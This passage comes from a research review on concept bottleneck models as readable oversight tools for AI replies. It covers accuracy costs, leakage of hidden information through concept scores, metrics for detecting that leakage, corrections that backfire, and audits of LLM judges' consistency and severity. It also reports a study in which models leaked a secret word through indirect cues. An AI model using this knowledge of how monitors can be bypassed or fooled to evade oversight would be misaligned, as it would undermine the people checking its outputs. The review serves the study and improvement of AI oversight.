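The corrected bottleneck comes within 2 points of the black box on every dataset. Direct labelling does much worse on SST2, but this is weak evidence against systems that ask a language model about each concept, because the comparison put the method at a disadvantage. Labelling every DBpedia training text would have taken 560,000 × 476 queries, or about 267 million, so the researchers used a small model, Llama 3 8B, to label only 1,000 texts per dataset.

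When RoBERTa, another pretrained model, replaced GPT-2, direct labelling reached 92.7% on SST2 and beat the uncorrected bottleneck on three of the four datasets. GPT-2's 75.2% therefore probably reflects its difficulty in learning from 1,000 examples more than any weakness in the labels.

#### How the correction uses the right answer

Each concept belongs to the class for which ChatGPT proposed it. During training, the correction keeps a concept's score only if the score is positive and the text belongs to that concept's class. It sets every other score to zero.

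Suppose a positive review praises the cast but complains that the plot is slow, and scores 0.4 for "great acting" and 0.3 for "slow plot". The correction keeps the 0.4 but changes the 0.3 to 0. This builds a halo effect into the training data, because the example teaches the model to score "slow plot" as absent when the reviewer liked the film, even if the reviewer complained about it.

After the correction, anyone could work out the class from which group of concepts has scores above zero. The concept layer therefore learns to predict the class along with the concepts. When the system is in use, the layer has to infer the class from the text, as the black box does. With GPT-2, the correction raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.8 points, but that gain may come from the class information rather than better measurement of the concepts.

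The concept names are still meaningful. Crowd workers rated how well the texts that scored highest on a concept fitted its name. The corrected bottleneck averaged 4.1 out of 5, against 2.8 for direct labelling, although the two tied at 3.5 on SST2. In another test, the researchers deleted the concept "Overpriced", which changed the predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A separate model classified 79% of those reviews as strongly implying that something cost too much.

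But the high-scoring texts match the concepts only loosely. One of the highest-scoring texts for "Great chemistry between actors" is "hayek is stunning as frida", which praises a single performer. The crowd workers also did not compare the bottleneck before and after the correction, so their ratings can't show whether the extra accuracy came from the concepts.

One test would be to replace the similarity scores with random positive numbers before the correction. If accuracy on SST2 stayed near 90.7%, the class information would be enough by itself. The SST2 model also uses 208 concepts to decide between two classes, which makes it much harder to check than a company's short rubric.

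### Costs that grow with the number of possible answers

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, tested a different kind of bottleneck on tasks harder than sorting text into two classes or four topics. They attached small modules to several layers of a language model and trained the model to make its decision from the modules' outputs alone. Other language models named each output after training, based on the phrases that activated it, so nobody chose the concepts in advance.

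| Task | Measure | Black box | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | Accuracy | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| Toxic comments, main label | F1 | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| Toxic comments, 6 labels | Macro-F1 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| GoEmotions, 28 emotion labels | Macro-F1 | 52.3 | 45.9 |
| Missing verb, first guess | Accuracy | 52.7 | 50.8 |
| Missing verb, top ten guesses | Accuracy | 86.8 | 80.9 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the separate labels, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. On GoEmotions, the concept model's scores dropped most on the rare labels. In the verb test, where the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary, it did slightly better than the black box on auxiliaries such as "have" but 4.5 points worse on ordinary verbs, where many more answers are plausible.

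These losses are hard to divide among the three sources because the modules' outputs had no agreed meaning before training, so no output could be a wrong score for its concept. On GoEmotions, Ranjbar and colleagues tested a control with the same modules but without the extra training that made their outputs more selective and less repetitive. It scored 45.1, about as low as the concept model. The loss therefore seems to come from forcing the decision through the modules, or from the difficulty of training them, rather than from making the outputs easier to interpret.

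Macro-F1 rose to 50.9 when the researchers first trained the language model on GoEmotions in the ordinary way, then froze it and added the concept modules. This recovered over three quarters of the gap, so most of the original loss was avoidable even with the bottleneck in place.

Predicting text in general is an even broader task than filling in verbs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without a concept layer just before the output. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer worsened performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap therefore reflects both the concept layer and the smaller amount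 of training.

We should not expect the same from a readable oversight rule. Steerling-8B draws on over 33,000 named concepts, and it also has an unnamed channel for whatever they leave out. Madsen and colleagues found that larger models relied more on the concepts and less on that channel, which is encouraging. But a model that can fall back on unnamed information loses less accuracy from an incomplete list of concepts than one that can't.

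### Grading with a written rubric

Marking students' work is closer to oversight, because the grade is supposed to follow from stated criteria. *REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested bottlenecks on short computer science answers, essays and reading-comprehension answers. Three experts wrote seven or eight concepts for each dataset, such as "Use of Evidence". Two language models rated the answers on these concepts, and the experts reviewed the ratings.

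With RoBERTa as the pretrained model, the researchers' bottleneck model outscored the black box on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 1.9 points of macro-F1. With T5, it scored about 2 points lower on two datasets and about 2 points higher on the third. Across five pretrained models and the three datasets, it scored higher in 12 of 15 comparisons. A bottleneck model without the researchers' additions roughly matched the black box when both used RoBERTa.

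These gains are less surprising because the bottleneck learned from more labels. For every training answer, it received seven or eight expert-reviewed ratings as well as the grade, while the black box received only the grade. As with the birds, the extra labels might have helped a black box just as much.

Not every bottleneck model was accurate. When Zhao and colleagues adapted the method from *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* to grading, it appeared to give every answer in a dataset the same grade. It graded 29.8% of the short answers correctly. This may be because the method's concepts are meant to belong to particular classes, whereas clarity or relevance matters to every grade.

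Zhao and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of wrong scores. With RoBERTa, their scorer agreed with the reviewed concept ratings only 64% to 76% of the time. Replacing its scores with the reviewed ratings barely changed the accuracy of the final grades, although correcting that many errors should have helped considerably. Replacing the scores with wrong or random ratings lowered accuracy by 30 to 45 points when the researchers changed the largest number of concepts.

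The grades clearly depend on the concept scores, but the test may understate how much the scorer's mistakes reduce the grades' accuracy. It first replaced the scores that the scorer was most confident about, which were probably already right. The final rule was also trained on the scorer's outputs, so perfect ratings differed slightly from its training data. Retraining the rule on the reviewed ratings would give a better estimate.

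### Searching for missing concepts

If the list is incomplete, a language model can help to look for what is missing. Feng and colleagues built a search method, BC-LLM, that keeps a short list of concepts and repeatedly tries to improve it. Each step works as follows:

1. Remove one concept from the list.
2. Take part of the training data, such as half, and find phrases that help to predict the outcome beyond what the remaining concepts already predict.
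3. Show these phrases to a language model, which proposes replacement concepts as questions.
4. Have the language model answer the new questions for every example.
5. Use the rest of the data to decide whether to accept a replacement.

In the simplest version, the probability of accepting a new concept is

α = min(1, L_new / L_old)

L_new is the probability that the list with the new concept assigns to the outcomes in the second part of the data, and L_old is the probability that the old list assigns to them. The method always accepts a new concept that makes those outcomes more probable, and half the time it accepts one that makes them half as probable. A persuasive but useless suggestion therefore tends not to last, because the method tests it on different data from the data that prompted it.

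The most informative test used real hospital notes with simulated outcomes. Feng and colleagues generated each outcome from five known concepts, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired. They used a weighted formula of the same type as the final rule, so any loss of accuracy could not come from the rule being too simple. They then compared the search with a model that was given the five true concepts. With 400 examples, the search performed as well, so it had apparently found close enough substitutes for all five. This is a favourable case for the search, because real decisions may not depend on five clear questions.

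The task was to tell apart bird species within the same family from real photographs, using 4 to 10 concepts. The researchers didn't tell the language model that the labels were bird species. BC-LLM identified 68.0% correctly, against 66.4% for an image network called ResNet, a difference well within the margin of error. Accuracy was 64.0% with concepts that a language model suggested without repeated revision, and 65.8% with attributes that people chose and labelled.

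Feng and colleagues think the image network overfitted the small datasets, learning details that didn't carry over to new photographs. They had also retrained only its last layer, so a stronger network might have done better. Still, the result suggests that short concept lists have a real advantage when data are scarce, because they have fewer weights to get wrong.

BC-LLM averages the predictions of several concept lists from its search, so an auditor has to read all of them to understand a decision. Some of the concepts it chose for predicting hospital readmission were also vague, such as a "complex medical history". The readmission model scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.60 for the hospital's existing model. But the plausible range for its score was 0.58 to 0.70, and the test didn't compare it with a black-box model that read the notes.

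In *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, Wang (2026) used a language model to score conversations from 0 to 4 on eight concepts. A classifier used the scores to identify which of six things a customer wanted, such as a refund or news of an earlier refund. Given the classifier's errors, the language model revised the list to ten concepts. The final classifier was right on 47 of 54 test conversations, while one based on word counts was right on 36. Both had only 60 training examples. The comparison shows the value of a language model's existing knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the concept bottleneck loses, because it included no black-box language model.

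A second experiment bears on whether the rule is too simple. Wang predicted the qualities of a good reply from the concept scores, then used the prediction to pick out the real reply from 15 candidates. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, a weighted sum scored 0.284 and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.335. Adjusting how strongly training keeps the weights small raised the weighted sum's score to 0.327, so most of the gap came from a poor choice of that setting rather than from the rule's simplicity.

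Wang then turned the learned relationship into seven written rules and gave them to a language model that wrote replies. The model succeeded on 29 of 30 conversations with the rules and 28 with a basic prompt, a difference too small to mean much. It also read the whole conversation and applied the rules itself, so its replies did not have to depend on the concept scores.

### Scoring by parts or as a whole

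All of these tests involve a trained classifier, but many oversight systems would otherwise use a holistic judge. The evidence on that comparison is mixed. FormalJudge did much better than a holistic judge, while Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the scorer read the whole rubric and gave one rating.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, ran a more controlled comparison. A judge model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to call the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang gave the judge one of four instructions:

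- Break the candidate answer into separate claims and check each against the reference.
- Judge the candidate as a whole, with a rubric that mentions correctness and completeness.
- Break the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Break down both.

Each dataset supplied 200 questions, and each question had two candidates. One candidate was a copy of the reference. On ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and need several answers, the other candidate contained only the first half of those answers and counted as partially supported. On TruthfulQA, the other candidate was a wrong answer, usually a common misconception.

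| What the judge breaks down | ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | ASQA, GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing (holistic) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

On ASQA, the holistic judge did 7 to 16 points better than the judge that broke down the candidate, across four models. On TruthfulQA, the judge that broke down the candidate did better, but by at most about 3 points, and the difference was statistically clear for only two of the four models, Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

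#### Why omissions are hard to catch

Suppose the reference gives the dates when Congress passed the 13th Amendment and when the states ratified it, and the candidate gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865. Breaking the candidate into claims produces one correct claim, so the judge can check every claim and still call the answer fully supported, even though a date is missing. Breaking down the reference produces two claims, one of which has no match in the candidate.

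A misconception is different because the candidate contains the error. The error appears on the list of claims, and the judge can detect that the reference contradicts it.

GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it broke down the candidate, compared with about 47% when it made an overall judgement and 87% when it broke down the reference. In a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.6, explicitly asking about completeness in the candidate instruction did not improve the results.

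Designers of oversight systems face the same choice. A fixed rubric works like the broken-down reference, because people decide what to look for before they see the reply. If the rubric includes "warns about side effects", a reply without that warning fails that criterion. A system that builds a new list each time, as SafetyAnalyst does, has no such preset item to check.

But checking against a fixed list can be too strict. Zhang had language models write new answers to 50 ASQA questions and treated the full answers as supported, although some may have been incomplete. The judge that broke down the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of them. Zhang also labelled 60 of the original answers by hand and accepted nine that the test counted as incomplete, including the one about the 13th Amendment. By those labels, breaking down the candidate did slightly better than judging it as a whole for all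 three models tested, and breaking down the reference did worst. The labels came from one person and the methods differed by only a few answers, but the ranking depends on whether an incomplete answer counts as wrong.

The experiment doesn't test a full bottleneck, because the judge gave the verdict itself instead of a formula computing it from the separate checks. The requested format also put the verdict before the list of claims, so a judge that followed that order committed to a verdict before writing down the breakdown. A system that computes the verdict from the checks might do better or worse.

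### When the cost is small and when it is large

The loss of accuracy tends to be small when there are few possible verdicts and the concepts come from the same standard that defines the right answer, as with arthritis grades. A short list of concepts may even improve accuracy when there are only a few dozen or a few hundred training examples. The loss grows when the verdicts are numerous or finely divided, when important concepts are missing, or when the system checks only what a text contains and the fault is an omission.

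Many oversight tasks resemble the cases where accuracy fell most. Serious violations are rare, and rare labels had the largest losses in the emotion test. Many faults are also omissions, such as medical advice without a caveat. If 1% of a system's replies are harmful, an average accuracy of 99% would mean little, because a rule that never flagged anything would achieve it.

The black boxes in most of these text tests were also small models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both from 2019. A current model would be better both at judging a text as a whole and at scoring named concepts, so the old results don't show whether the accuracy gap has grown or shrunk.

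A company can measure the gap on its own task by having people rate the concepts and decide the right verdict for each reply in a sample. The sample needs to be fairly large and include enough violations. With 300 replies and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so a test of that size could miss a loss as large as the ones on AG News or SST2.

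## Experiments that measure leakage

A rule can be accurate without depending on what its concepts mean, so accuracy tests can't detect leakage. One test for leakage is to give a system concepts that should be useless and see whether it still predicts the answer.

### Useless concepts that predict the answer

Mahinpei and colleagues measured leakage in 2021 using images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The images included no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was always "absent". Half of the digits were odd, so a rule that used only these true values could do no better than chance.

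In one experiment, researchers trained a scorer on two concepts, with no training on whether numbers were odd or even. They then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the scorer's probabilities, and it was still right 69% of the time.

The extra accuracy came from how the images vary. They vary most along one direction, and an image's position along it predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The scores for "four" and "five" both correlated with this position (−0.72 and −0.67), so an image's probability of being a four indicated its approximate position, even though no image was a four.

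In another experiment, they used only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and replaced the concepts with meaningless ones defined by arbitrary boundaries through the space of pixel values.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

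The advantage of soft scores grew from 3.4 to 14.1 points. Even the yes-or-no values reached 78%, so a company can't conclude that its criteria are relevant to the verdict just because they predict it well. The final predictor was a neural network, though, and a weighted sum would probably extract less from the same scores.

The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts, such as the range of the scores. In a task with three mutually exclusive concepts, predictions from the true concept values were 74.5% accurate. Predictions from soft scores were 95.9% accurate when the scores could take any value, and 89.5% accurate when the scorer mapped them to between 0 and 1.

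*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* presents a general check for leakage, which is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so any accuracy above guessing must come from somewhere else. The researchers also replace the model's concept scores with the true values, and a drop in accuracy suggests leakage. Their own model showed no sign of leakage in these tests, but a "label-free" bottleneck, which learns its concepts without human labels, leaked strongly.

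### Two leakage scores

For concepts that do bear on the verdict, Parisini and colleagues use the net measure described earlier, which they call concepts-task leakage:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity carries about another. As before, ĉ is the concept score, c is the true value, y is the right verdict and H is uncertainty. Suppose half of the company's replies deserve a flag, so H(y) is 1 bit. If the true value of consent contains 0.20 bits of information about the verdict and the score for consent contains 0.35, CTL is 0.15.

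Their other measure, interconcept leakage, compares two concepts with each other:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) / √(H(ĉ₁)H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁; c₂) / √(H(c₁)H(c₂)))

The square roots put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose asking for private data and misleading the user are in fact unrelated, but the scorer tends to rate both high together, as a halo effect would cause. The second fraction is then zero and the first is positive, so ICL is positive. A system's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

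To test the measures, Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of models that looked the same in ordinary evaluations but leaked different amounts. They then replaced every concept score with its true value. The last column shows how far the corrected model fell short of a rule trained on true values from the start.

| Data | Leakage | Concept accuracy | Final accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
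| Table of made-up numbers | Lower | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| | Higher | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Images of flat shapes | Lower | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| | Higher | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Images of solid objects | Lower | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| | Higher | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The last model got every concept and every final answer right, to the precision reported, but replacing its concept scores with the true values ruined its performance. The scores already rounded to the true values, so the replacement only removed finer differences, such as that between 0.97 and 0.6, which the rule had learned to use. A reviewer who correctly confirmed that each concept was present would have made the system much worse.

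CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs. Across eight versions of five datasets, CTL's correlation with the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and ICL's from 0.41 to 0.86. The correlation for an older measure, the oracle impurity score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. So CTL is informative, but it can't replace correcting some scores and measuring accuracy afterwards. Parisini and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy after correction as a reliable sign of leakage in ordinary bottlenecks, but good performance after correction doesn't rule leakage out.

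### When a low leakage score is misleading

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, calculated CTL and ICL for four kinds of concept model. Their images show cartoon robots of two invented types that differ in features such as head and foot shape. The researchers wrote the rule that assigns the types, so they know exactly what a list of concepts leaves out. In this test the list named six specific foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had foot shapes that never appeared in training.

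They also rounded some of each model's concept scores to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the model's yes-or-no answer for any concept, so a system that uses only those answers should lose no accuracy. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose scores they rounded.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Own answers, rounded | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
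| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The energy-based model has by far the lowest leakage scores, but only because it predicts the robot's type from the image and ignores its concept scores until somebody intervenes. An auditor who looked only at CTL and ICL would rank it as the most trustworthy of the four. Replacing scores with the model's own answers exposes the problem, because the model then has to use its concepts and loses 6 points.

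The ordinary bottleneck's scores, by contrast, contain some extra information, but rounding them did not hurt performance. The researchers had fitted its rule to yes-or-no values, so the extra information apparently did not affect the verdict.

Information can also be present in a form that the rule can't use. The concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score. From those numbers, a separate classifier could tell with 99% accuracy whether an unfamiliar foot was pointy or flat. The model's own final step, which had been trained on other feet, made little use of those numbers.

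CTL and ICL measure what the concept scores contain, but an auditor mainly wants to know what determines the verdict. The leakage scores in the table also come from a single training run per model, so small differences mean little. If a formula computes the verdict from concept scores alone, the system can't bypass them as the energy-based model does. A language model that reads both the scores and the original text before giving the verdict could still bypass them.

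### Concepts labelled by vision-language models

The bottlenecks so far learned from correct concept labels. Many newer systems get the labels from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Debole and colleagues examined the result in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*. Their measure, LEAK, works as follows:

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the right answer, weakest first.
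2. Train a simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts, and another on the model's scores for the same concepts.
3. Record how much better the scores do, and count zero if they do worse.
4. Repeat with one more concept each time until the whole list is in use, then average the results and rescale them so that the maximum is 1.

The weakest concepts should reveal little about the answer. If the model's scores for them predict it well, they must contain something else.

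The study used three datasets. Shapes3D has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to detect whether a red pill-shaped object is present. CelebA has photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as glasses or a smile, and the task is to predict the recorded gender. The third comes from Koh and colleagues' bird-identification task, with all 112 attributes.

Debole and colleagues first compared the machine labels with the reference labels. For the bird photographs, a small version of the model LLaVA was right 92% of the time when it reported an attribute, but it found only 66% of the attributes that were present. On CelebA the two figures were 69% and 67%. On Shapes3D both were 13%, although the concepts were simple shapes and colours. They suspect that the artificial scenes were too unlike the model's training images.

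They then trained bottlenecks on the different labels. In the table, "LLaVA" refers to a bottleneck trained on that model's yes-or-no answers about each concept in each training image. "CLIP" refers to a label-free bottleneck that learns from how closely each image matches each concept's description.

| Data | Source of concept labels | Final F1 | Concept quality | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Reference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
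| | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| CelebA | Reference | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Birds | Reference | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The final answers were often about as good with machine labels as with reference labels, even when the concepts were much worse. On CelebA, the bottleneck trained on LLaVA's answers matched the 0.95 scored by the one trained on reference labels, but its LEAK score was almost the maximum. Debole and colleagues conclude that prediction accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated.

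The concept-quality column is better for comparing systems than for judging any one of them, because many of its values are hard to interpret on their own. The paper defines concept quality as the area under the ROC curve, where guessing normally scores 0.5, but many of the values are far below that.

The low LEAK scores for birds also provide limited reassurance. LEAK counts only what the concept scores reveal beyond the true attribute values, which probably identify most species already, so leakage can add little. The CLIP-based model identified birds almost as well as the reference version despite having far poorer concepts, so its LEAK of 0.01 doesn't show that its concept names describe what it uses.

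Of the systems in this study, the LLaVA version is closest to an oversight system that asks a language model written questions. Current models would label these images much better than a small LLaVA. Better labels should improve concept quality, but they wouldn't necessarily remove leakage, since LEAK was 0.41 on CelebA even with the reference labels.

### A fixed rule as a test of the concepts

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that add a layer to an existing image network, leaving the rest unchanged, to convert the network's internal values into concept scores. On a task with 100 kinds of object, concept layers from published methods were only slightly more accurate than random layers of the same size.

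They then looked for a test that a layer with meaningless concept scores would fail. They used computer-generated images of coloured, textured shapes in 36 classes, for which they knew the correct rule for determining the class from the concepts. They applied that rule to the concept scores and compared the results with those of a rule fitted to the same scores.

| Concept labels used in training | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, fitted rule | Accuracy, correct rule |
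|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The fitted rule's accuracy revealed none of the failures. With labels from Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a written description, the fitted rule was always right, while the correct rule scored barely above the 3% or so expected from guessing.

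Random labelling errors did almost no harm because they tend to cancel out during training, but systematic errors don't. If a labelling model applies the label "boat" whenever there is water, the concept layer learns to detect water under that label.

Average concept accuracy was also a poor guide to performance under the correct rule. Grounding DINO had the highest accuracy of the three labelling models but the worst result under that rule. It seldom detected the concepts. Any one image lacks most concepts, so a scorer that usually answers "absent" is right about most of them, but its answers do not help distinguish the classes.

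Schmalwasser and colleagues distinguish this failure, which they call unfaithfulness, from leakage. A score can misrepresent its concept without carrying extra information about the answer, or carry extra information without misrepresenting its concept. Both problems are easier to miss when the rule is fitted to the scores. In a similar case involving text, the smallest scorer for Rule Based Rewards misjudged insults 98% of the time but still gave a usable reward. A company that writes its rule by hand is partly protected, because bad concept scores will usually produce visibly bad verdicts.

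### Why corrections can fail

Correcting a score can erase leaked information that the rule depends on, as in the earlier tumour grade example. Skirzyński and colleagues found this in two sets of real photographs, where they compared concepts labelled by humans with concepts labelled by CLIP.

| Task | Concept labels | Accuracy before correction | After correcting all uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
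| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species | People | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

Anyone who chose a bird model by its initial accuracy would pick the one that corrections make far less accurate. The bird results come from one training run, but the gap is very large. For skin lesions, partial correction was the most harmful. Accuracy fell to 60.0% when a simulated expert could correct at most two concepts per image.

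In the robot experiments with three automatically produced concept sets, replacing the label-free bottleneck's scores with true values lowered its accuracy by 5 to 15 points on the robots whose scores changed. Replacing them with the bottleneck's own rounded answers lowered it by 5 to 11 points. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the original scores, whatever replaced them. Leakage may not explain all of the loss, because the replacements were unusually high or low scores, and the rule had rarely been trained on such values together.

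The researchers also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, make the corrections. It was right about 80% of the robots' concepts, the same as their simulated expert. But across the complete list of concepts and the list with missing foot shapes combined, the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the model's recovered only 11%. On the complete list alone, the model's corrections slightly lowered accuracy. The model was no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the model's answers about knees, the results swapped too.

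Corrections can also fail because they leave the extra information in place. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied models that make up for missing concepts by also passing unnamed information from the image to the answer. These models did well on familiar images. But even after a simulated expert had corrected every concept, a concept embedding model was much less accurate on images with slight random noise than on clean ones, because the noise had altered the unnamed information and correcting the concepts could not fix it. After full correction, an ordinary bottleneck was equally accurate on noisy and clean images, because the corrections replaced everything its rule used.

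In Rule Based Rewards, the existing reward model is a channel of this kind. If that model misjudged replies in a language that was rare in its training data, the error would remain in the total reward even if a reviewer corrected all 20 or so features.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose reducing the unnamed information when an input seems unfamiliar. They multiply each concept's share of it by 1 − H(p), where p is the concept's probability and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. None of the unnamed information remains at a probability of 0.5, about half remains at 0.9, and about 92% remains at 0.99. Their model responded much better to corrections on unfamiliar images than earlier models did. But the method relies on the model's confidence falling when conditions change, so it gives little protection when the model is confidently wrong.

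### What remains untested for text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images and from predictors that researchers trained for the purpose. Skirzyński and colleagues' software can describe the robots in text and omit a chosen feature, but their leakage scores are for images.

A literature search found no direct measurement of leakage in the concept scores that a prompted language model gives to text. The closest result is from McInerney and colleagues, whose predictions from hospital notes got worse on every task when they rounded the language model's answers. Leakage would produce that pattern, but so would the loss of legitimate information about the model's uncertainty.

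Some evidence suggests that language models have trouble keeping information out of what they write. Holtzman (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five leading models a secret word and told them not to reveal it in their writing. The word never appeared, but the topics, imagery and settings revealed it up to 79% of the time. Short jokes did not reveal it, mostly because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was. A concept score is even shorter than a joke, but a soft score can take many values, so it is hard to say which result is the better guide to how much a score would leak.

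For text scored in this way, at least three things are therefore unknown:

- how much the soft scores reveal about the verdict beyond what people's own ratings of the same concepts reveal
- how much of that survives rounding, in the form of mistakes that line up with the verdict
- whether people's corrections still improve the verdicts when the system meets a new language or a new kind of user

A company could investigate the first with a version of the parity experiment. It would collect replies to users who had not consented to anything, with half the replies deserving a flag for other reasons, and have the scorer rate consent in each. It would then fit a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the consent score alone and test it on held-out replies. Since none of the users consented, accuracy clearly above 50% would be leakage. With 400 test replies, the standard error is 2.5 points,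 which is small enough to detect a leak that raises accuracy to 60% but not to 52%.

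## Audits of language models as raters

The test for leakage in the consent score assumes that the scorer would rate the same replies the same way next month, but it may not. Exam boards have long dealt with human markers who are inconsistent over time, mark too harshly, or let a general impression affect every mark. Some researchers now use the boards' methods for checking markers to audit language models.

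### Asking the same question twice

A language model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at a temperature of 0 the model should always pick the most probable word. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often two small models changed their verdicts on repeated trials. At a temperature of 1, the rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The researchers attribute the remaining changes to the way the provider's computers round numbers and group requests.

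Larger models' scores also vary between runs, though for some models only slightly. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each grade the same 15 Thai bar exam answers three times at a temperature of 0. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

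Consistency also depends on the concept. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were highly consistent when they rated the coherence of summaries, but every model was inconsistent when rating fluency. Part of the inconsistency on fluency may come from the measure, which gives low values when nearly every text deserves the same score. Still, high average consistency across a rubric can hide one criterion that the model scores almost at random.

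### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* measures consistency and accuracy separately, since a scorer can give the same score every time and still be wrong. The audit was pre-registered, meaning that its hypotheses and tests were fixed before the main data collection. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had scored every essay. Each model graded each essay at least three times, at a temperature of 0.7.

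The largest fault was severity, a rater's general tendency to score high or low. On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

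The human ENEM scores are a rough reference because they came from online practice platforms and each essay had only one set of scores. The ASAP essays, scored by two trained raters, give a firmer comparison. On each set of essays, the two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

Severity does the most harm when a score has to pass a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays when their human scores would have passed them. Adding a fixed correction, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut this to 10%. But the corrected model wrongly passed another 16% of the essays, so about a quarter of its results were still wrong.

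A fixed correction is also not always suitable, because the models' harshness can vary with essay quality. On two of the four ASAP sets, the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, and on another set they were harsher on the weak essays.

#### Changes between versions

Severity also changed whenever a newer version replaced an older one. The table shows average differences from the human ENEM scores.

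| Change of version | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
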